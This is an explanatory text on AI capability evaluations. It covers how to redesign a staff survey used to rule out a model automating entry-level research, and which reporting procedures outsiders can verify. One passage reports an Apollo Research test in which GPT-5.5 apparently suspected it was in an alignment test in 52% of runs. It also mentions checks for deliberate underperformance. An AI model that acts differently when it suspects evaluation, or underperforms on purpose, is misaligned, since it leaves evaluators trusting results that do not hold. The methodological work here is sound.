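### Redesigning a 16-person rule-out survey

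Suppose a company asks 16 employees whether a new model can replace an entry-level researcher, and none says yes. If a share *p* of all eligible staff would have said yes, the chance that 16 randomly chosen people include none of them is (1 − *p*)^16, which is about 5% when *p* is 17%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, up to 17% of eligible staff could still disagree. To lower that limit from 17% to 5%, the company would need 59 people who all say no. The calculation assumes that the employees were chosen at random, so it doesn't apply if a manager picked them.

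The share of staff who say yes is also not the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If all 16 think there is a 30% chance that it has, none of them will tick "more likely than not", and the company will report a unanimous "no" even though everyone takes the risk seriously. If five of the 16 say yes because they misread the question, the share will be 31%, but that does not mean there is a 31% chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

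A better survey could work like this. The particular numbers are illustrations, and a company could defend others.

1. The company lists everyone who has used the model for at least 40 hours of research work. An outside evaluator draws 60 of them at random. If only 16 people qualify, the company asks all of them, which removes the sampling error but not the errors they share.

2. The evaluator also recruits ten outsiders with the same access and time, and a few managers or staff who study productivity, whom METR considers better placed than individual researchers to judge gains across a company. It reports each group separately.

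3. The form has a neutral title and no statement of which safety level depends on it. It lists ten duties of an entry-level researcher, the tools and budget the model may use, and a date. Two short questions check that the respondent has understood, so nobody has to guess later who misread it.

4. Respondents estimate the probability that the model could perform all ten duties by that date as well as a new colleague. They may enter any percentage or "1 in ...", and a random half get the question in its negative form. A second question asks for the probability that the model at least doubles the pace of research while people still choose the direction, because METR objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out a dangerous acceleration.

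5. Respondents predict the model's success on 20 tasks whose results another team has kept secret.

6. The evaluator collects the answers without passing names to the company. Everyone then receives the same written summary of the arguments on both sides and may revise their estimate once. The evaluator keeps both answers.

7. The company has already given the evaluator its decision rule. The survey supports a rule-out only if the median probability is at most 1% for the staff and for the outsiders, no more than six of the 60 staff give more than 10% or fail to answer, and the 20 predictions are not on average more than 5 percentage points too low. The rule uses first answers, and the evaluator applies it separately to both questions in step 4.

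8. The evaluator publishes the form, the rule, the number of people invited in each group, every first and revised estimate without names, and the results of the 20 predictions.

Suppose that 57 of the 60 staff answer, their median is 0.5%, and five of them give more than 10%. Adding the three missing answers to those five makes eight, so the survey does not support a rule-out. The company can't change this result by writing to the five, and must either find stronger evidence or act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

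Passing the survey shouldn't be enough for a rule-out, because 60 colleagues can all miss the same problem. The company should also have to show that the model fails at demanding tasks. The survey is more useful for blocking a rule-out, since a dozen worried researchers are a good reason to look again even when the test results are reassuring.

A company could still distort the survey by setting the 40-hour requirement so that only the model's builders qualify, defining the ten duties so that no model could perform them all, or running three surveys and publishing only one. The evaluator can counter this by approving the list and the duties beforehand and announcing each survey when it begins.

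### Which procedures an outsider can verify

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, with 28 criteria in six categories and model examples. Developers can use it as a checklist, and outsiders can use it to judge whether a report gives enough detail to assess the quality of the tests. The first version doesn't cover tests in other fields, such as cyberattacks or AI research. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. Those reports were written before the standard existed, so their gaps were not breaches of it.

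Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, which are broader and include more about the people involved. An evaluator fills in six kinds of information: who did the work, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the result. The evaluator must also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The 20 reports they scored averaged 0.86 out of 2. Four documents from Google DeepMind ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so a developer that can write a fuller report does not always do so.

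OpenAI's own list for outside evaluations includes the claim, the set-up, the budget and the checks for cheating, refusals and deliberate underperformance. These details matter because a score alone can mislead. In a test by Apollo Research, GPT-5.5 answered correctly even when it had reason to think that high scores would block its release. But its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of those runs and in none of the comparison runs, which makes the result less reassuring. OpenAI's list does not include who chose or paid the evaluator, which audit cards would supply.

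A complete form can describe a poor evaluation. For example, Staufer and colleagues would give full marks for review to an evaluator who stated that nobody had reviewed the work and justified the omission. Readers can verify some procedures from a good report, but for others they have to trust somebody who was there.

| Procedure | What readers can check if the evaluator publishes it | What only someone with inside access can check |
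|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | Whether the conclusion follows the dated rule | Whether the team had already seen results when it wrote the rule |
| Neutral wording and full scale | The form itself | Whether the company tried other wordings first |
| Anonymity and equal follow-up | First and revised answers | Whether managers spoke to respondents privately |
| Blinding | How often assessors guessed the model | Whether somebody told them |
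| Known-answer questions | The questions and the assessors' accuracy | Whether the answers leaked |
| Separate scoring | Both sets of marks, from which anyone can calculate kappa | Whether the graders conferred |
| Second team | Its methods, time and result | Whether it had the same access as the first |
| Staff opinion against outcomes | Both sets of figures | Whether the company dropped less flattering measurements |
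| Every defensible choice | The calculations, with a record of each run | Whether the record is complete |

Several entries in the last column concern the order of events, and a developer can prove part of that order without revealing secrets. Before a test, it can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its decision rule, a short code that software calculates from the text and that changes if anyone alters a word. When the developer later releases the rule, readers can recalculate the code to confirm that the text is the original. A developer could cheat by publishing fingerprints for ten different rules and releasing only the rule that suits the result, so readers should ask to see the text behind every fingerprint.
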